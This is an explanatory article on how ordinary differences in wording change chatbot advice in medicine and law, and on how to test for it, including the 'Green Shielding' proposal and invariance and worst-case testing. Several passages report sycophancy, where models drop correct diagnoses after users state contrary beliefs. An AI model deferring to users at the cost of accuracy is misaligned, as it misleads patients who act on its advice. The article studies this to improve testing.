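# How ordinary differences in wording change AI advice in high-stakes decisions, and how to test for it

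## AI advice and the many ways of asking for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write replies. People ask these chatbots about their health, legal disputes and work, and some act on the replies. People also word their questions differently. One patient writes a single line and another writes a page, and some make typing errors or add a guess of their own. The advice can differ even when the facts in the messages are the same, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. This matters most when the person asking is about to make a choice that is hard to undo.

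### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the text that a language model works from, and the user's message is only one part of it. The company that runs the chatbot usually puts its own instructions first. The prompt also includes earlier messages from the conversation and, in some services, personal data. For example, since July 2026, adult users in the United States have been able to let ChatGPT use their medical records and Apple Health data, a feature OpenAI introduced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

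Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds.

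Engineers call the random draw sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much room it leaves to chance. If *z* is the score of a token and *T* is the temperature, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model has written "You should see a doctor" and, at a temperature of 1, the next word is "today" with a probability of 60%, "soon" with 30% and "if" with 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, the same scores give about 69%, 26% and 5%. At 2, they give about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks "today" almost every time. A single draw can change the rest of the answer a good deal, because every later token depends on the ones before it. An answer that continues with "if" goes on to list conditions, while one that continues with "today" has already advised a same-day visit.

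So the same prompt can produce different advice on two occasions. Rewording the prompt, by contrast, changes the scores themselves, and with them the odds of every possible answer. Someone who asks once, rephrases, and gets different advice cannot tell whether the new wording or random sampling caused the difference. To separate the two, a tester has to run each wording several times. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times at a temperature of 0.7 in *Green Shielding*, the paper that gave this line of research its name.

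### Advice that feeds a decision

Decision support means using an AI system to inform a consequential choice that a person still makes. AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) describes a typical case. Rakesia Wilson, an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works 70-hour weeks, regularly asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment or whether she can keep an eye on it. She still decides whether to go, but if the chatbot wrongly reassures her, she may not see a doctor when she needs to.

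*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026, found that 34% say they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. OpenAI executives stressed to reporters in July 2026 that ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, but Pew's figures suggest that much of the public uses chatbots for something close to diagnosis.

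People other than patients also ask AI for advice. A clinician might describe a puzzling case and ask which conditions she could have overlooked. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* advertised better clinical answers for healthcare staff in November 2026. A litigant without a lawyer might ask whether a deadline has passed or an offer is worth taking, and an official might ask whether an application falls under a rule. Li and colleagues point out that people who want legal or policy guidance may leave out the jurisdiction, the stage of the proceedings or the relevant facts. A request that lacks facts needed for a sound answer is an underspecified query, and patients write many of these too.

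These users differ in how well they can catch a bad answer. The clinician can check it against her training and the patient in front of her. The patient at home and the litigant asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer, and each sees only the reply to the one wording they happened to choose.

### The same facts in different words

Suppose two people ask an AI about the same symptom. One writes, "I am 52. For two days my chest has felt tight when I climb stairs. It passes after a few minutes of rest. What could this be?" The other writes, "I'm so scared and I can't sleep for worrying. I'm 52, and for two days my chest has felt tight when I climb stairs. It passes after a few minutes of rest. Please, what could this be??" Both messages give the same age, symptom, duration, trigger and relief. The AI has made a mistake if it tells one writer that the tightness could come from the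 heart and needs prompt attention, but gives the other breathing exercises for stress.

Benign variation means differences in how people without hostile intent make the same request, such as wording, tone, order, typing errors or irrelevant detail. These differences are part of normal use. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 14% of health-related search queries contain typing errors, and notes that people looking for health information are often tired, sick or cognitively impaired.

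The line between a change of wording and a change of fact is not always clear. Even the frightened message above is close to that line, since anxiety can cause a tight chest and a careful doctor would note the sleeplessness. A harder example comes from an experiment in which members of the public consulted chatbots about written medical scenarios. Andrew Bean of Oxford University, one of the researchers, described it in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, a 2026 NPR story. Two participants had the same scenario, a life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other did not use that description, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying home.

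The participants were describing the same case in different words, but the second message lacked a clue that doctors listen for, so part of the difference was missing information. As Bean put it, "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model." A fair test has to separate the effect of wording from the effect of missing information, because the remedies are different. A model that reacts to tone needs to respond more consistently, whereas a model that lacks a fact should ask for it.

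Not every imperfection does harm, either. Joshi and colleagues gave three models (a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model for biomedical text) health-related tasks containing typing errors, sound-alike words or missing words. In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. Missing words lowered performance the most, which fits the distinction raised by the headache case, since a model can still use a misspelled symptom but not a deleted one. However, the tasks were classifying short texts and answering questions about medical notes, so the result is little evidence of how these errors affect open-ended advice to a worried patient.

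Researchers had studied prompt sensitivity for some years before they turned to such patients. Li and colleagues review that work and list three well-documented sources of instability: the formatting of a prompt, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, and hints about what the user believes or prefers. Such hints can lead a model to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, known as sycophancy. One earlier group had studied clinical prompts, but mostly for narrower tasks such as classification and extracting information from text.

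### The vocabulary of testing

Much of the language for testing AI systems comes from computer security. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures, usually by acting as an attacker. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions framed as a scene in a novel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories don't fit the woman with the tight chest, who only wants a good answer. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers sometimes define robustness narrowly, as resistance to attempts to exploit a system for unsafe responses. A study of benign variation examines how a model behaves in ordinary use.

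The basic tool of such a study is the perturbation, a controlled change to an input, made to see whether the output changes. Joshi and colleagues illustrate theirs with a question about how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus" (yellowing of the whites of the eyes) and quality of life, according to a hospital discharge summary. One version drops the last letter of "affect" and swaps two letters in "discharge". Another replaces "did" with "deed" and "in" with "inn". A third omits the words "icterus" and "life". Everything else stays the same, so any consistent difference in the answers, beyond what chance produces, must come from the change.

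A changed answer is not necessarily worse. To tell whether it is, testers need a reference standard, which is the answer, set of answers or scoring guide they compare outputs with. For an exam question, the standard is the answer key. For open-ended advice, it may be a rubric, a list of things a good reply should contain. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic scenarios and such rubrics.

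In diagnosis, the natural standard for judging advice is often a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that doctors think could explain a symptom. For chest tightness when climbing stairs, the list might include angina (pain from a poor blood supply to the heart), asthma, anaemia and acid reflux. Doctors then consider which conditions are most likely and which would be most dangerous to miss. Two chatbot replies can both be medically reasonable but differ in whether they list angina.

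A single experiment can produce tens of thousands of replies, far more than physicians can read, so researchers commonly use a model judge, a language model that grades or matches the outputs of another model. A typical task is deciding whether "heart attack" in a reply matches "myocardial infarction" in the reference standard. Some model judges are known to favour text from their own model, and some favour an answer because of its position in a pair. Li and colleagues therefore had two clinicians review a sample of their judges' matches. The clinicians usually agreed with the matches the judges found, but they often found at least a partial match where the judges had found none.

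### The Green Shielding proposal

In April 2026, Li and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, statisticians and physicians from Berkeley, the University of California San Francisco and three other universities, published their proposal, whose name plays on red-teaming. They divide the field into "AI Safety I", which covers catastrophic and worst-case risks, and "AI Safety II", which covers the routine risks that ordinary users meet. They argue that the second kind has received too little attention, although most use of AI is not hostile.

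The group wants to give users something like the instruction manual that comes with a commercial product. Chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but it includes no guidance on how to describe a symptom, what to leave out or when to distrust the reply. A manual would have to be based on measurements, and the group does not claim to have written one yet. It studies how each model behaves as a finished product, partly because few academic researchers have the means to retrain a leading model.

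Unlike a drill, a chatbot keeps changing after its user has read the instructions, which weakens the comparison with a manual. The group tested two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-mini and the older GPT-4.1-mini), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By July 2026 OpenAI was already answering health questions with GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. Advice about phrasing that works for one model may not work for its successor, so the proposal's testing method will probably stay useful longer than any particular tip.

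That method has three requirements, called the CUE criteria. Context means the test tasks should represent real-world use. Utility means the reference standards and measures should capture what makes an answer useful for the task. Elicitation means the perturbations should reflect the realistic ways users' inputs draw out different answers.

The criteria grew out of a broader framework for data analysis that Bin Yu, the paper's senior author, set out with Karl Kumbier in 2020. The framework requires any analysis to be predictable (it matches the real task), computable (it is feasible) and stable (its conclusions hold up under reasonable variation). Context and utility serve predictability, and elicitation serves stability. Chatbot makers accept at least part of the premise. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician who helps lead OpenAI's physician network, told reporters that the company has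 to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified", according to Fierce Healthcare.

Li and colleagues first tried their criteria on medical diagnosis, using 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service. They name education, law and public policy as further fields, along with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over several steps by using tools or taking actions. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced agents for healthcare organisations that operate a computer and work across several pieces of healthcare software. A person reads a chatbot's advice before anything happens, but an agent may take several steps on its own. A small difference in how the user states a goal can then lead to a different action, and the user may not see where the difference arose.

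## How ordinary variation differs from an attack

A variation is benign if the writer has no hostile aim, but it can still justify different advice, as when a sincere user leaves out a symptom or gets a date wrong. Before calling a difference in advice a failure, a tester has to separate the facts that bear on the decision from the way the writer presents them.

### Facts and presentation

A fact bears on a decision if changing it could change the right answer. The day of the week makes no difference to someone asking about a rash, but it may determine whether a litigant has missed a deadline. Everything else is presentation, including tone, order, spelling, length and asides. Li and colleagues had a language model sort each patient's message into demographics, patient-reported symptoms, and objective results such as test values. They built their reference standards from those fields alone,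 so that a patient's alarm or a stray detail about work would not affect which diagnoses counted as correct.

When only the presentation changes, the decision should stay the same, even if the reply's wording differs. The 52-year-old who wrote in a panic about a tight chest may deserve a gentler answer than the one who wrote calmly, but both need the same advice about how soon to see a doctor. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that calling an AI system robust means little until someone specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". In the chest example, the urgency of the advice must be robust to changes in the writer's tone.

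Removing or changing facts is different from rewording them. GPT-4.1-mini answered 59.9% of a set of medical exam questions correctly with the full case, and 38.0% after Li and colleagues deleted the patient's symptom history. That drop shouldn't count as instability, because the history was part of the evidence. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* describes a test of adding information, using 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive fields, some with the user's background and some without. Adding the background raised the safety scores of six models by 43.2%.

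When a user leaves out important information, the best response is often to ask for it. The same researchers built a system that collects background before answering. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. Declining to answer can also be right. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 175 medical questions that clinicians agreed require them. GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, well above the 20% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often refused to answer, which the researchers think may have been the better behaviour.

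Fear is a cue that does not fall clearly on either side. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme at an Australian health service where staff, before taking a child's vital signs, asked parents and other caregivers whether they were worried that the child was getting worse. The data covered more than 24,000 children. Of those whose caregivers voiced concern, 6.9% went to intensive care, compared with 1.8% of the others. After adjustment for other variables, caregiver concern predicted admission to intensive care more strongly than any abnormal vital sign did.

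That study has limits as a guide to chatbots. Staff escalated care when a caregiver was worried, which may have led to some of the admissions. A parent answering a nurse's question is also different from an adult writing "I'm so scared" about himself. Still, a tester who removes every sign of fear as mere tone could be removing evidence of how ill the person is.

The phrase "the worst headache I've ever had", which separated the two participants in Andrew Bean's account, is just as hard to place. Patients often use it to describe a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, according to the review *Subarachnoid hemorrhage*. However, *Other primary headaches* holds that the diagnosis is helped by the speed of onset, with pain going from nothing to its maximum within seconds or minutes, and not by severity itself. Even then, only about 15% of these "thunderclap" headaches come from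 such a bleed, and *Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache* adds that no single feature of the history or examination can confirm it or rule it out. So the phrase is partly emphasis and partly a hint that the pain came on suddenly, which the patient has not stated. A good reply to either participant would have included a question about how fast the pain came on.

A patient's sex affects which conditions could explain pain in the lower abdomen, but it should not affect whether the chatbot takes the pain seriously. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticises fairness research for concentrating on identical treatment, but warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that current models do poorly on tasks that require recognising real differences between groups, and that forcing identical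 treatment can produce serious factual errors. A test that swaps "he" for "she" and counts every changed answer as a failure would therefore penalise some correct answers.

With cues like these, a tester can ask clinicians whether the cue changes the right answer in each case, and report the doubtful cases separately. The direction of the change in advice also matters. Giving more urgent advice because a patient sounds frightened may be reasonable, but giving less urgent advice for that reason is much harder to justify when her symptoms are the same.

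### When the answer should hold and when it should move

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes CheckList, a method for testing language software that includes two kinds of test based on the distinction. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the output, and the model fails if the output changes. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should affect the output in a known way, and the model fails if the output does not change in that way.

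They tried both on programs that judge whether a tweet about an airline is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada", should not change the verdict, but Google's commercial system failed this test 20.8% of the time. Adding "You are lame." or a similar insult should not make a program rate a tweet as more positive, but the same system did so in 34.6% of cases. Those programs are long out of date, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same test designs to large language models.

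Both tests compare two outputs with each other, so they don't need a reference standard and take little work to set up. For the same reason, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

Adding "I'm so scared" to the message about the tight chest is an invariance test if the testers have decided that fear is only a matter of presentation in this case. For a directional test, they could replace "It passes after a few minutes of rest" with "It has not stopped for an hour, even lying down", which should make the advice more urgent.

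A sound study needs both invariance and directional tests. A program that replied "See your doctor this week" to every message would be dangerous, yet it would pass every invariance test and fail only the directional one. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found that neural networks were too sensitive to changes irrelevant to their task and also failed to react to many relevant ones. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that defending classifiers of handwritten digits against small changes to an image made them more likely to ignore changes in its meaning. An attack that exploited this could reduce the true accuracy of some defended classifiers to that of random guessing. Chatbots may not behave like digit classifiers, but a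 developer who trains a chatbot to ignore wording has good reason to check that it still reacts to facts.

Gu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on medical questions with images. When they shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, which they attributed to chance or to less distraction from the wrong options. For 40 questions, they then replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers warn that the new images may also have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop. Even so, the shuffling test alone would not have revealed the problem.

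### Average error and worst-case error

The error rate that a tester finds depends on how someone chooses the changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote this down for image recognition, with one formula for changes that occur naturally and another for changes that an attacker selects. They expressed both as accuracy. As error rates, which are one minus the accuracy, the formulas are

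$$\text{average-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))\neq y\big)\right]$$

$$\text{worst-case error} = \max_{\|\delta\|<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the right answer, *D* is the population of inputs and *f* is the model. In the average-case formula, *c* is a change such as fog or blur, drawn from the set *C* about as often as it occurs in the real world, and E is the average over those draws. In the worst-case formula, δ is a small alteration that an attacker adds to the image. Its size must stay below a budget *b*, and "max" means that the attacker uses the most damaging alteration within that budget.

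Carrying the formulas over to text takes some care. *C* becomes the range of ways in which people really put their questions, so a common typing error counts for more than a rare one. An attacker on text has no natural budget of pixels. The limit might be that the meaning must stay the same, or there might be no limit at all, as with many jailbreaks. The worst-case formula also has the attacker use a single alteration for all inputs. Attackers who can tailor the alteration to each message will do at least as well, and for them the maximum moves inside the average:

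$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|<b}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the model errs and zero otherwise. Suppose people ask an urgent question in ten equally common ways and the model gets one of them wrong. The average-case error is 10%. The worst-case error over the same ten wordings is 100%, because an attacker would choose the wording that fails.

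The average depends on how often each change occurs, which is hard to know. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, and gave each kind the same weight in their overall score. Anyone testing a chatbot has to make similar choices about typing errors, anxious messages and missing punctuation, and the resulting average is only as realistic as those choices. Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined a measure of stability, the probability that the model's output stays the same after a change. This measure doesn't use *y*, so it expresses the invariance test as a formula.

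Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech recognition researchers had long worked on street noise and background chatter more than on malicious recordings, because the noise was always there and they had not solved it. Resistance to one problem does not guarantee resistance to the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be open to attack. But the two can overlap. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks helped considerably against common perturbations, even though attackers had already bypassed it. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that choose among options and found that models that resisted altered wording did not necessarily resist instructions an attacker had slipped into the input.

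### An example with invented figures

Suppose that a chatbot receives a million queries (all figures here are invented). Ten are attacks, and 90% of them succeed, which gives 9 failures. Another 10,000 concern urgent medical cases, and in 2% of those the user's wording flips the advice from right to wrong, which gives 200 failures.

Two hundred is more than nine, but this does not make wording the greater risk. The expected harm from each source is

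$$H = n \times p \times h$$

where *n* is the number of queries, *p* is the probability of failure and *h* is the average harm of one failure. (The EU's AI Act, as Tamponi and colleagues note, also defines risk by combining the probability of harm with its severity.) The two sources do equal harm when one successful attack is as bad as 200/9, or about 22, failures caused by wording. If the attackers only get the chatbot to swear, wording is by far the larger problem. If one of them gets usable help with a biological weapon, the nine failures could outweigh the 200 many times over.

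How much harm a flip causes is also uncertain, because some patients will go to hospital whatever the chatbot advises. If only one in ten of the 200 acts on the wrong advice, 20 harmful cases remain, and the break-even point falls from 22 to about two.

Unlike ordinary users, attackers also respond to success. Once a trick works, people share it, and ten attacks can become a thousand. Attackers can also keep trying. A trick that works 10% of the time has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>) of working at least once in 22 independent attempts. A worried patient has no reason to send the same question 22 times, so cutting the failure rate per message protects her much more than it hinders an attacker who keeps trying. In the example above, cutting the rate of wording failures from 2% to 1% spares 100 people a wrong answer.

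### Why defences against attackers do not help

An attacker wants the attack to succeed and can tell when it has. The harm usually falls on other people, such as the targets of a weapon or the owner of an email account that an AI assistant has been tricked into opening. When ordinary wording leads to bad advice, nobody wanted that result, and the harm usually falls on the person who typed the message or, if that person is a clinician, on the patient.

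Failures caused by ordinary wording are also harder to spot than attacks. A company can search its records for known tricks and for outputs that its rules forbid, but advice to take an aspirin and lie down breaks no rule and is reasonable for most headaches. The company could tell that the advice was wrong only by comparing it with the reply to a different wording, or by learning that the patient had collapsed, which it may never hear about.

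Companies defend chatbots against attack mainly by training them to refuse and by filtering out suspicious inputs. Neither message about chest pain contains anything suspicious for a filter to detect, and blocking the frightened one would cut off a person who may badly need help. Refusing all medical questions would make the replies consistent but useless. *Oyster-I* (2025) gives the example of a worried parent who asks about unproven remedies for a child. A flat refusal may leave the parent desperate and uninformed, and such refusals can push people towards unregulated sources. The paper favours a reply that acknowledges the concern, offers safe alternatives and points to trusted resources. That would be better, but the alternatives offered could still depend on how the parent worded the question.

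### AI Safety I and AI Safety II

Li and colleagues use "AI Safety I" for catastrophic and worst-case risks, which they associate with red-teaming, and "AI Safety II" for ordinary, non-hostile use. These labels mix whether the user is hostile with how severe the harm is, although a hostile user may want only something minor, such as a rude poem, and a catastrophe can happen without an attacker. Tamponi and colleagues report more exact terms from the research literature, where adversarial robustness concerns deliberate manipulation and natural robustness concerns changes that arise on their own. Those terms classify changes only by their source, regardless of how much harm results.

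Readers may also confuse the numerals with an older pair of terms. Safety researcher Erik Hollnagel published *Safety-I and Safety-II* in 2014, and *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013), a white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, explains his idea. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators look for the causes of accidents and remove them. Under Safety-II, it means that as many things as possible go right. If one operation in 10,000 fails, a Safety-I investigator studies that failure and pays little attention to the other 9,999 operations. EUROCONTROL argues that those operations succeed because people keep adjusting their work to conditions, which makes everyday variability a resource. It recommends using both approaches together.

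None of the 62 works that Li and colleagues cite is by Hollnagel, and they do not explain where their numerals come from. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), another paper in the field, does cite his book. The ideas overlap, since both shift attention from rare disasters to what happens every day. But Hollnagel's terms describe two ways of looking at the same system, while Li and colleagues use theirs to sort risks into two groups. Much of what they measure, such as dangerous conditions missing from a list of diagnoses, would count as Safety-I work in his sense. A study closer to Safety-II would examine conversations that go well, for example how a chatbot recovers from a vague first message by asking for the missing facts. Li and colleagues leave such multi-turn conversations to future work.

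The confusion is most likely in hospitals, where a patient-safety officer may well know the terms in Hollnagel's sense because NHS England (2015) has published a version of the white paper. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) disputes Hollnagel's contrast because his picture of Safety-I does not match what she has seen in 40 years of safety engineering.

### Where the boundary blurs

A patient and an attacker can type the same sentence. Li and colleagues added statements such as "I think the answer should not be acute myelogenous leukemia" to exam questions where that was the correct diagnosis. Someone could write this in good faith after misreading a web page, or write it to mislead the model.

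The added beliefs changed whether GPT-4.1-mini's answer was correct in 31.6% of cases. A sentence describing the patient as very worried did so in 13.6%. Given these figures and the change in overall accuracy, the beliefs must have turned about 21% of all answers from right to wrong and about 10% from wrong to right. For the sentence about worry, the figures are about 7% and 6%. Random sampling alone tends to move answers in both directions about equally, so it could explain much of the result for worry but cannot explain the imbalance for beliefs.

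However, the way the group chose the beliefs resembles an attack. They took the model's default answer to each question and had the user contradict it. Real patients do not know what the chatbot was about to reply, their guesses are sometimes right, and many offer no guess. So the 31.6% indicates how far a contrary belief could push this model, but it is a poor estimate of how often patients' own beliefs mislead it. To estimate that, testers would need to collect the guesses that patients really make, including the correct ones, and use them in the same proportions.

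A tester can therefore best separate ordinary variation from an attack by how she chose the wording, rather than by the text itself or the writer's intent, which she often cannot know. Results from wording sampled from what people actually write measure average-case error, while results from wording picked because it makes the model fail measure worst-case error, however innocent it reads. Exaggeration is a separate case because it changes a fact. A patient who calls moderate pain unbearable so that the chatbot will take her seriously is not hostile, but the advice may rightly change.

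An automated search for the worst paraphrase is the clearest mixture of ordinary variation and attack, because it applies an attacker's method to harmless text. A program rewrites a benign question until the answer changes. Lan and colleagues tested such edits and reported two rates, the share of questions on which at least one edit succeeded and the share of all edits that succeeded. The two rates can differ greatly. If every rewording had an independent 2% chance of flipping the answer, a user who sent one message would face a 2% risk, but a search through 50 rewordings would have a chance of 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%, of finding at least one flip.

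Searches for edits that make a model fail also turn up edits that distort the facts in the question. Lan and colleagues had two other models answer the edited questions, and counted a failure as genuine only if both still answered correctly. For the model used to develop the edits, this check cut the share of questions with at least one successful edit from 69.7% to 36.6%. Nearly half of the apparent failures came from edits that may have changed the question.

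Even so, a worst-case search is sometimes the right tool for benign text. A hospital planning to offer patients a chatbot will want to know whether any ordinary description of a heart attack, even a rare one, leads the chatbot to reassure the patient. If the search finds such a description, the hospital still has to find out how often patients write that way before it can estimate how many are at risk.

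## Why wording changes a model's answer

Researchers can search for a description of a heart attack that makes a chatbot fail, but finding one does not explain why the chatbot failed. In a few cases, they have altered a model's internal workings and seen its answer change, which is causal evidence for an explanation. In other cases, they have only a correlation or a conjecture that fits the results.

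### Near-ties

Suppose a model must answer yes or no to the question "Should I see a doctor today?" Let *g* be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". With only two possible answers and a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is

$$p(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

A gap of 0.2 gives "yes" a probability of 55%. If a rewording lowers the gap by 0.4, the probability falls to 45%, and a program that always picks the more likely answer switches to "no". If the gap starts at 3.0, the same reduction lowers the probability only from 95% to 93%.

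In real models, small wording changes tend to flip answers when the top two options are close in probability. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six open models on French questions with apostrophes or accents removed, or with typing errors added. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The researchers then sorted the originally correct answers into quarters by the difference in probability between the top two options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest differences had the highest share of answers that turned wrong.

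Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, added unrelated Wikipedia text to yes/no questions about images. The new gap was roughly a fixed multiple of the old one plus a constant. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, on questions about which objects an image contains, the relation was

$$g_{\text{new}} \approx 0.55\,g_{\text{old}} - 1.05$$

An answer that starts with a gap of 1.5 (82% "yes") ends at about −0.2 (44% "yes") and flips to "no". One that starts at 5 ends at 1.7 and stays "yes". The irrelevant text both weakened the model's preference and pushed it towards "no", so its effect was not just noise.

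The evidence that near-ties cause flips is correlational in both studies, because neither team controlled the size of the gap. Questions with small gaps may be unstable for some other reason, such as difficulty. The correlation could still help identify answers that are likely to flip. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical image model's uncertainty on a single run predicted which answers would flip. When an answer that flipped was compared with one that did not, the flipped answer had the higher uncertainty about 82% of the time.

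Rewording a question can flip a model's answer even when the model strongly favored that answer. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example about fluid around the lungs. "Is there pleural effusion?" produced a gap of 8.75, or a probability of more than 99.9% for "yes". "Is pleural fluid present?" means the same, but it produced a gap of −0.625, or about 35% for "yes".

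Wording affects the scores partly through the model's layers, which turn the prompt into successive lists of numbers. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the lists for two prompts with the same meaning grow further apart from layer to layer. Forcing the lists to match at one layer reduced the difference in output. This is causal evidence, but the models were small and the result nearly follows from the design, since matching internal states should lead to similar answers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied 50 open models and found that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter how a model combines the words, even when its answer stays the same.

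### Familiar vocabulary

When a model scores two answers almost equally, a small shift in the scores can change which one it gives. One suggested cause of such shifts is that models depend on familiar words more than on the meaning of a sentence. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks. The models ranged from about 0.3 billion to about 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A language model rewrote each benchmark twice. One version replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentences, for example from active to passive.

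| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with rearranged sentences | Correlation of model size with drop (synonyms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.84 |
| SQuAD, finding answers in Wikipedia passages (overlap with the right answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | −0.47 |
| AMEGA, open questions about clinical cases (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | −0.67 |

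The positive correlation on the exam questions means that larger models lost more points there, while on the other two benchmarks they were steadier. The exam result may be partly because weak models' scores had little room to fall. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about what guessing among four options would give, and dropped by only 0.9 points. Qin and colleagues found that greater size reduced sensitivity across their 50 models, so the evidence on size is mixed.

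The rewriting was also less faithful than the title suggests. In the team's example, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", which might make a student who knew the theory hesitate. Synonyms could replace words throughout a question and its options, whereas only sentences that met certain grammatical conditions could be rearranged, so some of the difference between the two may reflect how much text changed. Kostić and colleagues measured the drops experimentally, but the claim that models rely on surface vocabulary is still conjecture, and they leave the mechanism to future work.

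*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) ranked the changes differently. It tested models on yes/no questions about chest X-rays, using paraphrases that a second model had checked for equivalence. Synonyms such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax" flipped 6–8% of answers, and restructured sentences flipped 10–15%. Changes of framing, such as asking "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?", flipped 25–35%. The task probably affects whether words or structure matter more.

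Sadanandan and Behzadan also looked for a cause inside MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found one that responded to formality. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but 23 for "Big heart?" When the feature was active, the model tended to give cautious answers, usually "no". On a question about pleural effusion, the feature was almost inactive for the original wording and highly active for the paraphrase.

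They then removed the feature's contribution in 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the answer. On average, this restored 45% of the lost gap between "yes" and "no", and in 23 cases it completely reversed the flip. This is good causal evidence that formality affects one small model's answers, though it fully explains only about one flip in seven.

### Beliefs the user states

The 52-year-old with the tight chest might add, "I think it's just heartburn." Contrary beliefs like this swayed GPT-4.1-mini in Li and colleagues' test, and newer models can still be swayed. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. After each case was presented, a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms.

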